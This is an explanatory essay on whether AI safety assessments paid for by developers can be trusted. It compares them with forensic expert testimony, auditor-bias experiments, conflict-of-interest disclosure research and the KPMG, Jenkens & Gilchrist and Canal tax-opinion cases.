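# Can safety assessments commissioned by AI developers be trusted? Evidence from legal opinions, fairness opinions and audits

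## What it means for an AI developer to commission assurance

Assurance is work that gives other people grounds for confidence in a claim. For example, an accountant who signs off a company's books provides assurance to investors. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now write the argument that their own model is safe enough and hire outsiders to check it. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company will choose its own auditor. The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai pointed out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai heads Schellman, which has an interest in the matter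 because it sells AI assurance.

The developer is the commissioning party: it selects the assessor, sets the terms and usually pays. The relying parties are the people who act on the opinion, such as investors, customers, regulators and the public. An assessor who hopes for more work from the developer has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake or relationship that gives a reason to favour one answer. A favourable opinion does not prove that the conflict did any harm, since an assessor should also give a favourable opinion of a safe system. The concern is conflict-driven optimism, the part of the favourable lean that would be absent without the conflict.

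### Safety cases, risk reports, audits and evaluations

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a software flaw unaided. In a safety case, the author argues step by step from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how AI developers could do the same. The developer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and has to argue that it is safe enough. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risks from its own models, and it works much like a safety case. In an audit, someone other than the author checks claims or practices against stated criteria.

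Buhl and colleagues sketch a small safety case for a chatbot-like system open to the public. Simplified a little, it runs as follows:

- Claim: the system does not pose unacceptable risk. "Unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- Argument: the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a set of red lines.
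- Evidence: test results for each red line, expert advice on where the lines should lie, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much later improvements could add.
- Assumptions: users reach the model only through the developer's interface, and an AI monitor flags misuse to staff. Improvements also stay within a buffer, which covers a year of better prompting and tooling and a certain amount of further training. Past that point the developer must write a new case.

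They offer this as an illustration and do not vouch for it as a sound case, but it shows where the writer's preferences can influence the argument. The argument depends on the model failing certain tests, and a capable model will also fail them if nobody pushes it very hard. Whoever writes the case decides how hard to push, where each red line lies and how large the buffer should be, all while arguing for a conclusion.

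The criteria an auditor applies also matter. A company can pass an audit of whether it followed its own safety policy even if no one has shown that the policy keeps the model safe. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify the policy as well as show that the company complies with it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three kinds of outside check in a report on third-party assessments. Confirmation means outsiders re-run the developer's tests or examine its reasoning. Robustness work means they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means they mostly provide the developer with expertise or extra labor. A company could truthfully call any of these outside testing, but supplementation gives a relying party much less assurance because the outsiders hardly judge the safety claim.

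### Seven decisions that can bias an opinion

Commissioning an assessment means settling who selects the assessor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access, who can edit the report, who receives it, and who is responsible for errors. These roles need not all belong to the same party, and how each is assigned can bias the result even if no one lies.

A developer can influence the opinion through its choice of assessor, because competent assessors differ in how strict they are, especially where a field has no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. A developer that reads their earlier reports and hires the one whose approach it likes best will get a lenient opinion that the assessor sincerely believes. This is a form of opinion shopping, which means seeking a favourable opinion by asking several assessors or by choosing one by reputation.

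Payment can influence an assessor after they are hired. A long assessment involves many small judgment calls, such as whether an odd result deserves another week of work or whether a weakness is "minor" or "serious". An assessor who would like next year's contract may lean slightly in the developer's favour on each one without noticing. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) inside the company. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has said that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Changing who pays the assessor would not change who selects them, or the reverse, since a common fund could pay an assessor whom the developer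 picked, and a regulator could assign an assessor whom the developer pays.

A report with an openly narrow scope can mislead customers even if every sentence in it is true. Desai imagines an evaluator who agrees to such a scope, does the testing and issues a favourable report, which customers then take for a broader endorsement of the system. If the same firm also helped to design the safeguards, it is assessing its own work.

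Assessors can find only the problems that their access allows them to find. Repeating a developer's test may require a near-identical copy of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that assessors often have trouble getting these. The Forum also advises developers to share only the minimum information necessary, which is sensible for security but lets the developer decide what is necessary. An assessor who saw little can honestly report finding no problem, and a hurried reader may take this to mean that there is none. The developer can also usually withdraw access, which gives it leverage over the assessor.

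Some developers hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's public report. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the material could speed up its competitors. Even if that reason is good, readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

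Whoever receives an assurance report decides how much of it others see. If a developer commissions four reviews and publishes only the two that went well, the public record is misleading even if all four reviewers were honest. The White House accord provides for a committee of each company's own board to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It makes sense for a board committee to read these reports, but the public needs another way to see them.

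An assessor who wrongly fails a safe model annoys the client at once, but may lose nothing by wrongly passing an unsafe one unless a court, a regulator or a professional body can hold the assessor accountable. Without that accountability, assessors have an incentive to pass a model when the evidence is unclear.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. An assessor is independent in fact if a conflict of interest does not affect its judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the relationships involved would have no reason to doubt its impartiality. People who rely on an assessment cannot observe the assessor's reasoning, so they have to judge its independence by appearance, which is also what rules can most easily govern.

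Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This test covers financial ties fairly well but does not cover friendships. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at will and partly because of social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for accountants.

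That argument is about appearance and does not show that METR has ever softened a finding. An evaluator that volunteers its awkward connections also gives some evidence of candour. It is just as possible for a firm with no shares in the developer and no friends there to soften its findings because it wants the next contract.

### A worked example of opinion shopping

The figures here are invented. They show how much selection alone can do.

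In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 AI systems for review, and 200 of them are unsafe. An honest but imperfect reviewer passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. So 760 safe systems pass (800 × 0.95), along with 40 unsafe ones (200 × 0.20). Of the 800 systems that pass, 40 are unsafe, which is 5%. The review is useful because a relying party who accepts only systems that pass lowers their chance of getting an unsafe one from 20% to 5%.

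Now suppose each developer privately tries up to three such reviewers, stops at the first pass and discloses no failures. If the reviewers err independently, an unsafe system fails all three reviews with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The other 48.8% of unsafe systems, or about 98 of the 200, get a pass. Nearly all 800 safe systems also pass, since a safe system fails all three reviews with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Of the roughly 898 systems that pass, 98, or 11%, are unsafe. That share is more than double what it was with one reviewer per developer, even though the reviewers are just as honest.

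Among systems that pass only at the third attempt, about 93% are unsafe (25.6 expected unsafe systems against 1.9 safe ones). Anyone who saw the earlier failures would reject nearly all of these systems, but the certificate looks the same as one earned at the first attempt. This result assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If all three reviewers used the same methods and always reached the same verdict, the developer would gain nothing by trying more of them, and the figure would stay at 5%.

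Suppose instead that the developer goes straight to one lenient reviewer, who passes 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 200 of them unsafe, the reviewer would pass 760 safe systems and 160 unsafe ones, so about 17% of the systems that passed would be unsafe. The relying party already knew that 20% of all systems were unsafe, so it learns almost nothing from a pass. Requiring developers to disclose every review they commissioned would deal with the three-reviewer problem, but it would do little here, because the developer commissioned only one review, from a reviewer who passes most systems.

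### Why developers commission assurance at all

The case for involving developers is strong. They tend to have more information, expertise and resources than any regulator, and some of what they know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it, as Buhl and colleagues argue. Putting the burden of showing safety on them is therefore efficient. Few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so a developer that waited for a mature profession of outside assessors might wait a long time.

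Confidentiality is another reason to commission assurance. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators with deep access can study that material and report their conclusions. Developers also want the public's trust. NPR reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company has to be able to make "very confident safety cases" so that people are less anxious. Developers have their own reasons, too, for wanting to learn about a dangerous flaw before their customers do.

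These reasons support having the developer write the safety case and give reviewers access, along with some security vetting of assessors and some redaction. They are much weaker reasons for letting the developer choose its own assessor or decide who sees the result. A regulator could assign an assessor from a list of vetted firms, and the developer could share its knowledge with that assessor just as easily.

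### What the older professions can teach

Lawyers, investment banks, accountants and engineers have long given opinions to clients who chose them, paid them and hoped for a particular answer, while other people relied on the result. Their record is useful because much of it shows what happened after the opinion was given. Companies have gone bankrupt after auditors approved their accounts, and courts have ruled on schemes that lawyers had approved. In a few places, the rules on how these professionals were chosen or paid changed, and researchers measured what happened next.

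AI differs in two ways that could make the problem worse. First, it has few settled standards. Accountants have established rules, even if they sometimes stretch them, but the Frontier Model Forum reports a lack of technical standards for testing the most advanced AI models, which makes assessors' results hard to compare. Second, the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Both differences leave more room for honest disagreement, which makes it easier for an assessor's preference to decide the result unnoticed.

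Errors may also take a long time to show. Once a model is public, many people probe its safeguards, and they may quickly find a gap that the reviewers missed, but an error about the risk of a rare catastrophe can stay hidden for years. The safety case sketched above sets a limit on yearly risk of one in ten million. If the true risk were ten thousand times higher, at one in a thousand, there would still be a 99% chance of ten years passing without such an event, and the reviewer who passed the system would appear to have been right. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work in any industry, and that the nature of the risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, while critics say that they create a false sense of assurance. An accountant has some reason to fear a client's collapse, but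 an AI assessor who is wrong about a rare catastrophe may never be found out, or may be found out only after the harm is done.

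## Experiments on experts who know which side is paying

An assessor with a conflict of interest can slant an opinion deliberately, by reporting a more favourable answer than they know the evidence supports, or sincerely, because they have come to believe the more favourable answer. The resulting reports could be identical, but the two kinds of bias call for different remedies. A fine may deter a liar, but it is less likely to change the behaviour of someone who believes they are being honest.

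Records of real cases rarely show which kind of bias is at work. Often they cannot even show that taking the job changed an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already lean their way. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) calls this a selection effect and distinguishes it from an allegiance effect, in which experts shift towards a side after agreeing to work for it. Some experts also choose which side they will work for. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that 9% of the 206 American forensic psychologists who completed the survey in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) would work only for the defence in death-penalty cases. An experimenter can remove selection by randomly assigning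 experts to sides.

### Forensic psychologists who scored the same files

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files. They deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts came for free training in two risk-assessment instruments, then returned three weeks later and met a retired lawyer, who posed as an attorney for one side and gave them a 15-minute pep talk. According to a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), the lawyer also hinted at future work if the job went well. Only four experts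 saw through the deception.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgment than the Static-99R. The PCL-R, scored out of 40, requires the expert to judge traits such as whether someone is superficially charming. The Static-99R, scored out of 12, relies mostly on facts such as age and past convictions.

On the PCL-R, prosecution experts scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than defence experts. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. Pacific Standard reported that the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, when ordinary error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, at 0.14 to 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R, according to Short. If scores follow a bell curve with the same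 spread on both sides, an effect of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert outscores a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. At 0.14 the figure is 54%. Accounts differ on whether the Static-99R gap was statistically significant in one of the four cases or in none.

A more objective instrument therefore seems to reduce bias in the score, but experts still decide how to present it. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that how they reported Static-99R results varied with the side they usually worked for. Selection could explain this difference, because the survey did not assign evaluators to sides. In AI, a model's score on a fixed test is more like a Static-99R score, while a judgment that its safeguards are "adequate"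 is more like a PCL-R score.

Experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35, and the defence's from about 17 to 34. Even at the largest effect size, the side an expert worked for accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores, so nobody could have identified a biased report by reading only that report. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it measures the gap between the sides but cannot show which side was further from the truth.

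Follow-up surveys don't establish whether these experts were sincere. The experts mostly agreed that allegiance was a problem in their field but often had what Murrie and Boccaccini call a "blind spot" about themselves. Public employees, for example, suspected private practitioners. These answers fit sincere bias, but an expert who had knowingly skewed a score would probably have given the same ones.

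### Private estimates with a reward for accuracy

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested sincerity more directly. They began with 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five short cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a loss-making football team whose liabilities exceed its assets by $12 million, and books the $212 million difference as an intangible asset. Half the auditors read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those in the external auditor role approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

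With about 65 auditors on each side, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to fifteen percentage points. The pressure was also slight, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody had to face a client. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had recently left Arthur Andersen after its conviction for obstructing justice and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

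In the second experiment, 112 paid volunteers worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents advised their clients in a report that both sides saw, then privately estimated the company's value for the experimenter alone. They were told to be impartial in this estimate and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance. Agents who had favored their clients only for show therefore had reason to stop. Yet the sellers' agents' private estimates averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' agents' averaged $9.8 million, compared with the professors' $14 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' valuation.

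The researchers also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some could receive up to $10 of "future business" at the client's discretion. The payment method did not significantly affect the private estimates, and even agents on a flat fee were partisan. But each pay scheme had only about nine agents on each side, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Payment did affect the public reports. Agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time in the other groups, and two-thirds of their revisions pushed it further in the client's favour.

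In a third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, the researchers paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. The sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but this difference could be chance. When offered a bet, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

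These results are good evidence that arguing for a client changes what people privately believe, but weaker evidence about auditors, who are supposed to be neutral from the start. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman acknowledge that the agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just said in public. The closest parallel in AI is a firm that helps a developer write its safety case and then assesses it.

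### Moral seduction and the deliberate trade

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, propose a theory of "moral seduction", in which small pressures accumulate until professionals slant their conclusions without noticing. Economists have often modelled a biased auditor as someone who chooses between a thorough audit and collusion with the client's managers, knowingly giving up accuracy if the fee is high enough. Moore and colleagues argue that such deliberate bias is the exception.

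They imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in one year. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, auditor and client are actively covering up what they have done. So one kind of bias can lead to the other, with deliberate fraud growing out of judgments the auditor made sincerely.

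The theory also relies on more ordinary habits of mind, such as scrutinising unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. According to research cited by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Most of an auditor's work is approving the client's proposals, and the same is true of someone reviewing a developer's safety case. However, when Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had half of their auditors work out their own valuation before seeing the client's, it made no significant difference.

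Fines should have different effects under the two views. Suppose a lenient opinion is worth $1 million in future fees and has a 5% chance of coming to light. A calculating assessor should refuse to give it once the fine exceeds $20 million. An assessor under moral seduction doesn't make this calculation, because they don't think they are doing anything that could be fined. Even an assessor with doubts has to weigh the certain, immediate loss of a client against a penalty that may never come. Fines could still work indirectly, if fear of them leads a firm to let internal reviewers overrule the person who deals with the client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues favour this kind of accountability, especially to reviewers whose views are hard to guess, because laboratory research suggests that it makes people more self-critical.

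Ethics training should reduce deliberate bias if it changes what people value or makes them more afraid of being caught. It should do less for sincere bias, because the trainees already think they comply. Gary Shamis, an accountants' representative, may well have been sincere when he told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Short gave some participants a summary of an expert witness's duties and found that it did not reduce their bias, although a study with 38 participants could have missed a modest benefit.

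Otzipka and Volbert (2026) tested a more structured method in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, and it did not help either. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of a child's allegation of abuse, and had about half of them use a grid to check each piece of evidence against three competing explanations. The grid had no significant effect. These experiments do not test years of professional training, but they give little reason to expect much from reminders and checklists.

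The same experiment also gives reason to doubt that allegiance effects always occur. The hiring party had no significant effect on the credibility ratings. It had only a small effect on which evidence people called most compelling. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments with the same materials, only one of which produced an allegiance effect. German experts must rule out alternative explanations before they call a statement credible, and ratings were low whichever side was hiring. This strict burden of proof, which resembles a safety case's starting assumption that the system is unsafe, might leave less room for bias, but nobody has tested that here.

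Separating assessors from clients should help whether the assessors' bias is deliberate or sincere, but the kind of bias affects how much separation is enough. If it is deliberate, taking away the client's power to reward or dismiss the assessor should be enough. If it is sincere, the assessor should also not advise the client or stay too long. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues suggest making companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule, since a new firm has no past decisions to defend. Because separation should help in both cases, the success of a reform such as the one tried with pollution auditors in Gujarat does not by itself show which kind of bias it corrected.

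### Disclosure

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The rules for bankers who give opinions on mergers are one example. The hope is that people who know about a conflict will discount the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In their experiment, advisers who could study jars of coins closely advised estimators who saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. The estimators earned more for accuracy, while some of the advisers earned more if the estimators guessed high. Estimators who knew of the conflict generally did not discount the advice enough, and advisers who had to disclose it exaggerated more. According to the researchers, some advisers felt that the warning gave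 them moral licence to exaggerate, and some exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

Disclosure makes the recipient's estimate worse whenever it increases the adviser's exaggeration more than it increases the recipient's discount. Suppose an adviser overstates a jar's value by $4 and the recipient subtracts $1, leaving an error of $3. If disclosure raises the overstatement to $8 and the discount to $3, the error grows to $5, even though the recipient has become more sceptical.

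*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reports that some later experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms soften the perverse effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas bias in fields such as medicine is usually unintentional. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Cain's own earlier result, which he was defending. An adviser who deliberately overstates the value of a jar of coins is not much like an assessor who sincerely believes that a model is safe. Disclosing a conflict might not make a sincere assessor exaggerate more, but it would not make the assessor impartial either.

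In both cases, the recipient still does not know how far to correct the advice. People do react to conflicts they know about. Research cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that patients who believe that doctors accept gifts from drug companies trust doctors less. But someone who learns that METR's staff have friends at AI companies cannot tell from that how much to adjust METR's findings, if at all.

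### From individuals to firms

The Murrie experiment tested practising professionals rather than students. They believed the job was real, and a 15-minute meeting was enough to move their scores. Real assessors may deal with a client for months. But the experts in the experiment worked alone for a day, with no colleague to check their scores and no public reputation at stake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman concede that perhaps the most serious limit of their experiments is that nobody faced punishment for fraud.

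A firm with many clients has a good reason to protect its reputation, and it can pay for a second opinion inside the firm. But the partner who handles an account may depend on that client for promotion. When Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reviewed research on whether larger audit firms resist pressure better, they found it inconclusive. These experiments also provide little evidence about the gradual slide at the centre of their theory, because each lasted only a session or a few weeks, while the theory describes change over years.

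The bias in a real market could differ in size from the bias in the experiment, because clients normally choose their experts and random assignment removes that choice. Short reports that an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues, covering 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, found a gap of 1.03 standard deviations between the two sides' PCL-R scores, compared with at most 0.85 in the experiment. We would expect a larger gap in the trials if lawyers' choice of experts added to the effect of allegiance, but 23 trials are too few to estimate how much it added.

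## Legal opinion letters and the tax shelters they supported

An opinion letter is a lawyer's or accountant's signed answer to a legal question, written for someone to act on. A lender may want a letter confirming that a borrower has the power to borrow, and a taxpayer may want one on whether a deduction would be upheld if challenged. Unlike the experiments, the boom in American tax-shelter opinions lasted for years, from about 1996 to 2003. Investigators later obtained the firms' emails, so we also know what some of the advisers privately thought.

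### Assumptions and grades of confidence

A lawyer writing an opinion letter usually lists the documents examined, recites the facts, states some assumptions and applies the law. The conclusion holds only if the facts and assumptions are true. Some of the facts are "representations", statements by the client or another party that the lawyer accepts without checking. This is normal, since a lawyer can't investigate a client's whole business before answering each question. But it allows a lawyer to reach the answer the client wants by reasoning carefully from a false premise.

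In US tax practice the author also grades the chance that the client's position would win in court:

| Grade | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | about 33% |
| Substantial authority | about 40% |
| More likely than not | just over 50% |
| Should | about 70–80% |
| Will | about 90–95% |

David Miller, a tax adviser at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), gave the first three figures as a witness in the U.S. Tax Court case *Canal Corp. v. Commissioner* (2010). On "should", he would say only that it is materially higher than "more likely than not". The figures for "should" and "will" are practitioners' rules of thumb.

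Every grade of opinion is based on the assumption that the stated facts are true. Suppose a "should" opinion means a 75% chance of winning, but the position depends on a fact that has only a 40% chance of being true. The actual chance of winning is then 30%, too low even for a "more likely than not" opinion, but the letter still says "should". A safety case that assumes its misuse monitor works has the same weakness.

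### Why a favourable opinion was worth money

A US taxpayer who substantially understates their tax normally owes a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, on top of the tax and interest. They can avoid the penalty by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Relying on a competent adviser who knew all the relevant facts can be enough. A tax opinion could therefore protect a taxpayer from the penalty even if it was wrong about the scheme. This protection mattered only when the opinion was wrong, because a taxpayer whose scheme succeeded had no penalty to avoid.

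Suppose a client pays $1.4 million for a scheme that saves $6 million in tax unless the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defeats it. Ignoring interest, the scheme is worth buying only if it has more than a 36% chance of surviving when failure brings a 20% penalty ($1.2 million), or more than a 23% chance when an opinion letter removes that penalty. Many schemes survived only because the IRS never noticed them, so a client could reasonably buy one that would probably lose in court.

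### KPMG and Brown & Wood

The accounting firm KPMG sold four tax shelters to more than 350 people between 1997 and 2001, for fees of over $124 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003). The report, written by the subcommittee's minority staff after a bipartisan investigation, found that KPMG told its staff to present the opinion letters to buyers as protection against penalties.

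The most lucrative shelter was the Bond Linked Issue Premium Structure, or BLIPS. In a simplified version, a bank lends a client's shell company $50 million at an unusually high interest rate and pays it a $20 million "premium" for accepting that rate. The company puts the $70 million into a partnership, which takes over the debt. For tax purposes, the client subtracts only the $50 million loan and so appears to have invested $20 million. About 60 days later, the client leaves the partnership, the bank gets its money back, and the client claims a loss of roughly $20 million that it never suffered. The bank risked almost nothing because the borrower had to keep 101% of the loan proceeds on deposit at the bank. The client paid a fee equal to 7% of the tax loss, which KPMG, the bank, the law firm and an investment firm called Presidio typically shared.

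Courts disregard transactions that have no purpose except to avoid tax, so the opinion letter depended on BLIPS having some prospect of profit. KPMG's template stated that the client had "independently reviewed the economics" and believed there was a reasonable opportunity for a reasonable pre-tax profit. KPMG wrote this representation and in some cases refused to let clients alter it, although Presidio had already told KPMG that the chance of a profit was "remote".

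KPMG's main technical reviewer resisted approving the BLIPS tax shelter for months. He finally wrote that he could "reluctantly live with a more-likely-than-not opinion". A more senior colleague asked, "Are we being paid enough to offset the risks of potential litigation". These emails show that some people at KPMG acted knowingly, though the reviewer seems to have given in because pressure from superiors wore him down.

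Clients could also get a second opinion from the law firm Brown & Wood, which became Sidley Austin Brown & Wood after a merger in 2001. A second letter adds evidence only if its author might have disagreed with the first. Raymond Ruble, a Brown & Wood partner, wrote in 1997 that his managing partner had approved a plan to develop and market tax products with KPMG and share the fees. For BLIPS, the two firms exchanged drafts of their letters and compared them side by side, and the letters contained many nearly identical paragraphs.

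The law firm earned at least $50,000 for each letter. One document seen by the Senate subcommittee indicates that the firm received this fee whenever a salesperson mentioned its name in a BLIPS pitch, even if the client never bought the letter. The IRS counted about 600 of the firm's letters, covering at least 13 tax products. At $50,000 each, they would have brought in $30 million. Once the firm had a template, each new letter cost it very little to produce. Some clients never spoke to a lawyer at the firm. One buyer of a similar shelter from Ernst & Young picked up his Brown & Wood letter at the accountants' office.

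Advisers also weighed their own possible penalties. A KPMG tax professional argued in 1998 that the firm should not register one shelter with the IRS even if the law required it, because an average deal would earn $360,000 and the maximum penalty was $31,000. KPMG never registered any of its tax products.

This calculation left out criminal prosecution. In 2005 KPMG admitted to a fraud that had created at least $11 billion of phony losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). It also admitted that the opinion letters falsely presented tax shelters as genuine investments. The Department of Justice said KPMG had earned at least $115 million in fees, and KPMG agreed to pay $456 million, about four times that amount. The agreement banned KPMG from selling pre-packaged tax products and restricted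 fees not based on hourly rates.

The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported that prosecutors dropped the charge once the firm had complied, while 16 former partners and two other people still faced trial. A judge later dismissed the charges against 13 defendants because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. In 2008 a jury convicted Ruble and two former KPMG employees, and Ruble was sentenced to six and a half years. Sidley Austin paid the IRS $39.4 million, and prosecutors did not charge the firm.

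### Jenkens & Gilchrist

At Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Dallas law firm with more than 600 lawyers, the same people designed the shelters, sold them and wrote the opinions. Paul Daugerdas ran this business from the firm's Chicago office, and its shelters included COBRA, HOMER and BART. The IRS (2007) estimated that about 1,400 investors would owe interest and penalties after following the firm's advice.

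Jenkens & Gilchrist admitted in 2007 that it had issued fraudulent opinions, and it accepted a $76 million penalty. By then about two-thirds of its lawyers had left and it was closing its last office, according to *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement With Jenkens & Gilchrist* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2007). Donna Guerin, a former partner, pleaded guilty and agreed to forfeit $1.6 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Former Jenkens & Gilchrist Partner Takes Plea in Tax Shelter Opinions Case*. Daugerdas received a 15-year prison sentence in 2014.

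This case challenges the view that reputation keeps assessors honest. Hundreds of the firm's lawyers had no part in the shelters, but their careers depended on its reputation, so they had strong reason to want somebody to check the Chicago office. The firm's explanation was that the people overseeing the office trusted its lawyers too much. The firm also received the fees years before the damage occurred.

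### An $800,000 "should" opinion

In 1999 Chesapeake Corporation, which later renamed itself Canal, wanted to leave the tissue business without immediately paying tax on a gain of $524 million. It did not buy a mass-marketed shelter. Its subsidiary, WISCO, put assets worth $775 million into a joint venture with the paper company Georgia-Pacific. On the same day the venture borrowed $755.2 million and passed the money to Chesapeake, leaving WISCO with a 5% stake in the venture.

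The transaction looks very much like a sale. Chesapeake treated it as a contribution to a partnership followed by a payout of borrowed money, which could defer the tax only if WISCO actually bore the risk on the loan. Georgia-Pacific had guaranteed the loan, and WISCO had promised to reimburse Georgia-Pacific for any principal it had to repay. But apart from its stake in the venture, WISCO was worth only about $157 million, 21% of what it might have to pay, and Chesapeake was free to remove most of that value.

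Miller, the PwC adviser, helped design the deal and then wrote the opinion on it. Chesapeake's board would not close without a "should" opinion, and PwC would receive its fixed fee of $800,000 only at closing. The penalty came to $36.7 million, so if such a letter reliably removed it, the letter was worth its price to any client who saw more than about a 2% chance of owing the penalty without the letter.

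The U.S. Tax Court ruled that the deal was a sale and upheld the penalty. It found that Miller had assumed that WISCO's promise had substance, which was the point in dispute. When asked at trial how PwC could give a "should" opinion without directly relevant legal authority, Miller replied that Chesapeake had requested it. The court also held that a taxpayer cannot reasonably rely on an adviser if the taxpayer had reason to know that the adviser had an inherent conflict of interest.

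Some of the court's criticism of PwC may have been unfair. The court complained of typographical errors, for instance, but had only a draft of the opinion because Chesapeake had not submitted the original. The penalty ruling troubled practitioners, according to TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court 'Misguided' in Accuracy-Related Penalty Decision Involving $800k PWC Flat-Fee Opinion*. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka suggested reading the ruling more narrowly, so that a fixed or contingent fee may prevent a taxpayer from relying on an opinion to avoid penalties only if the adviser promoted the deal and an anti-abuse rule undoes it.

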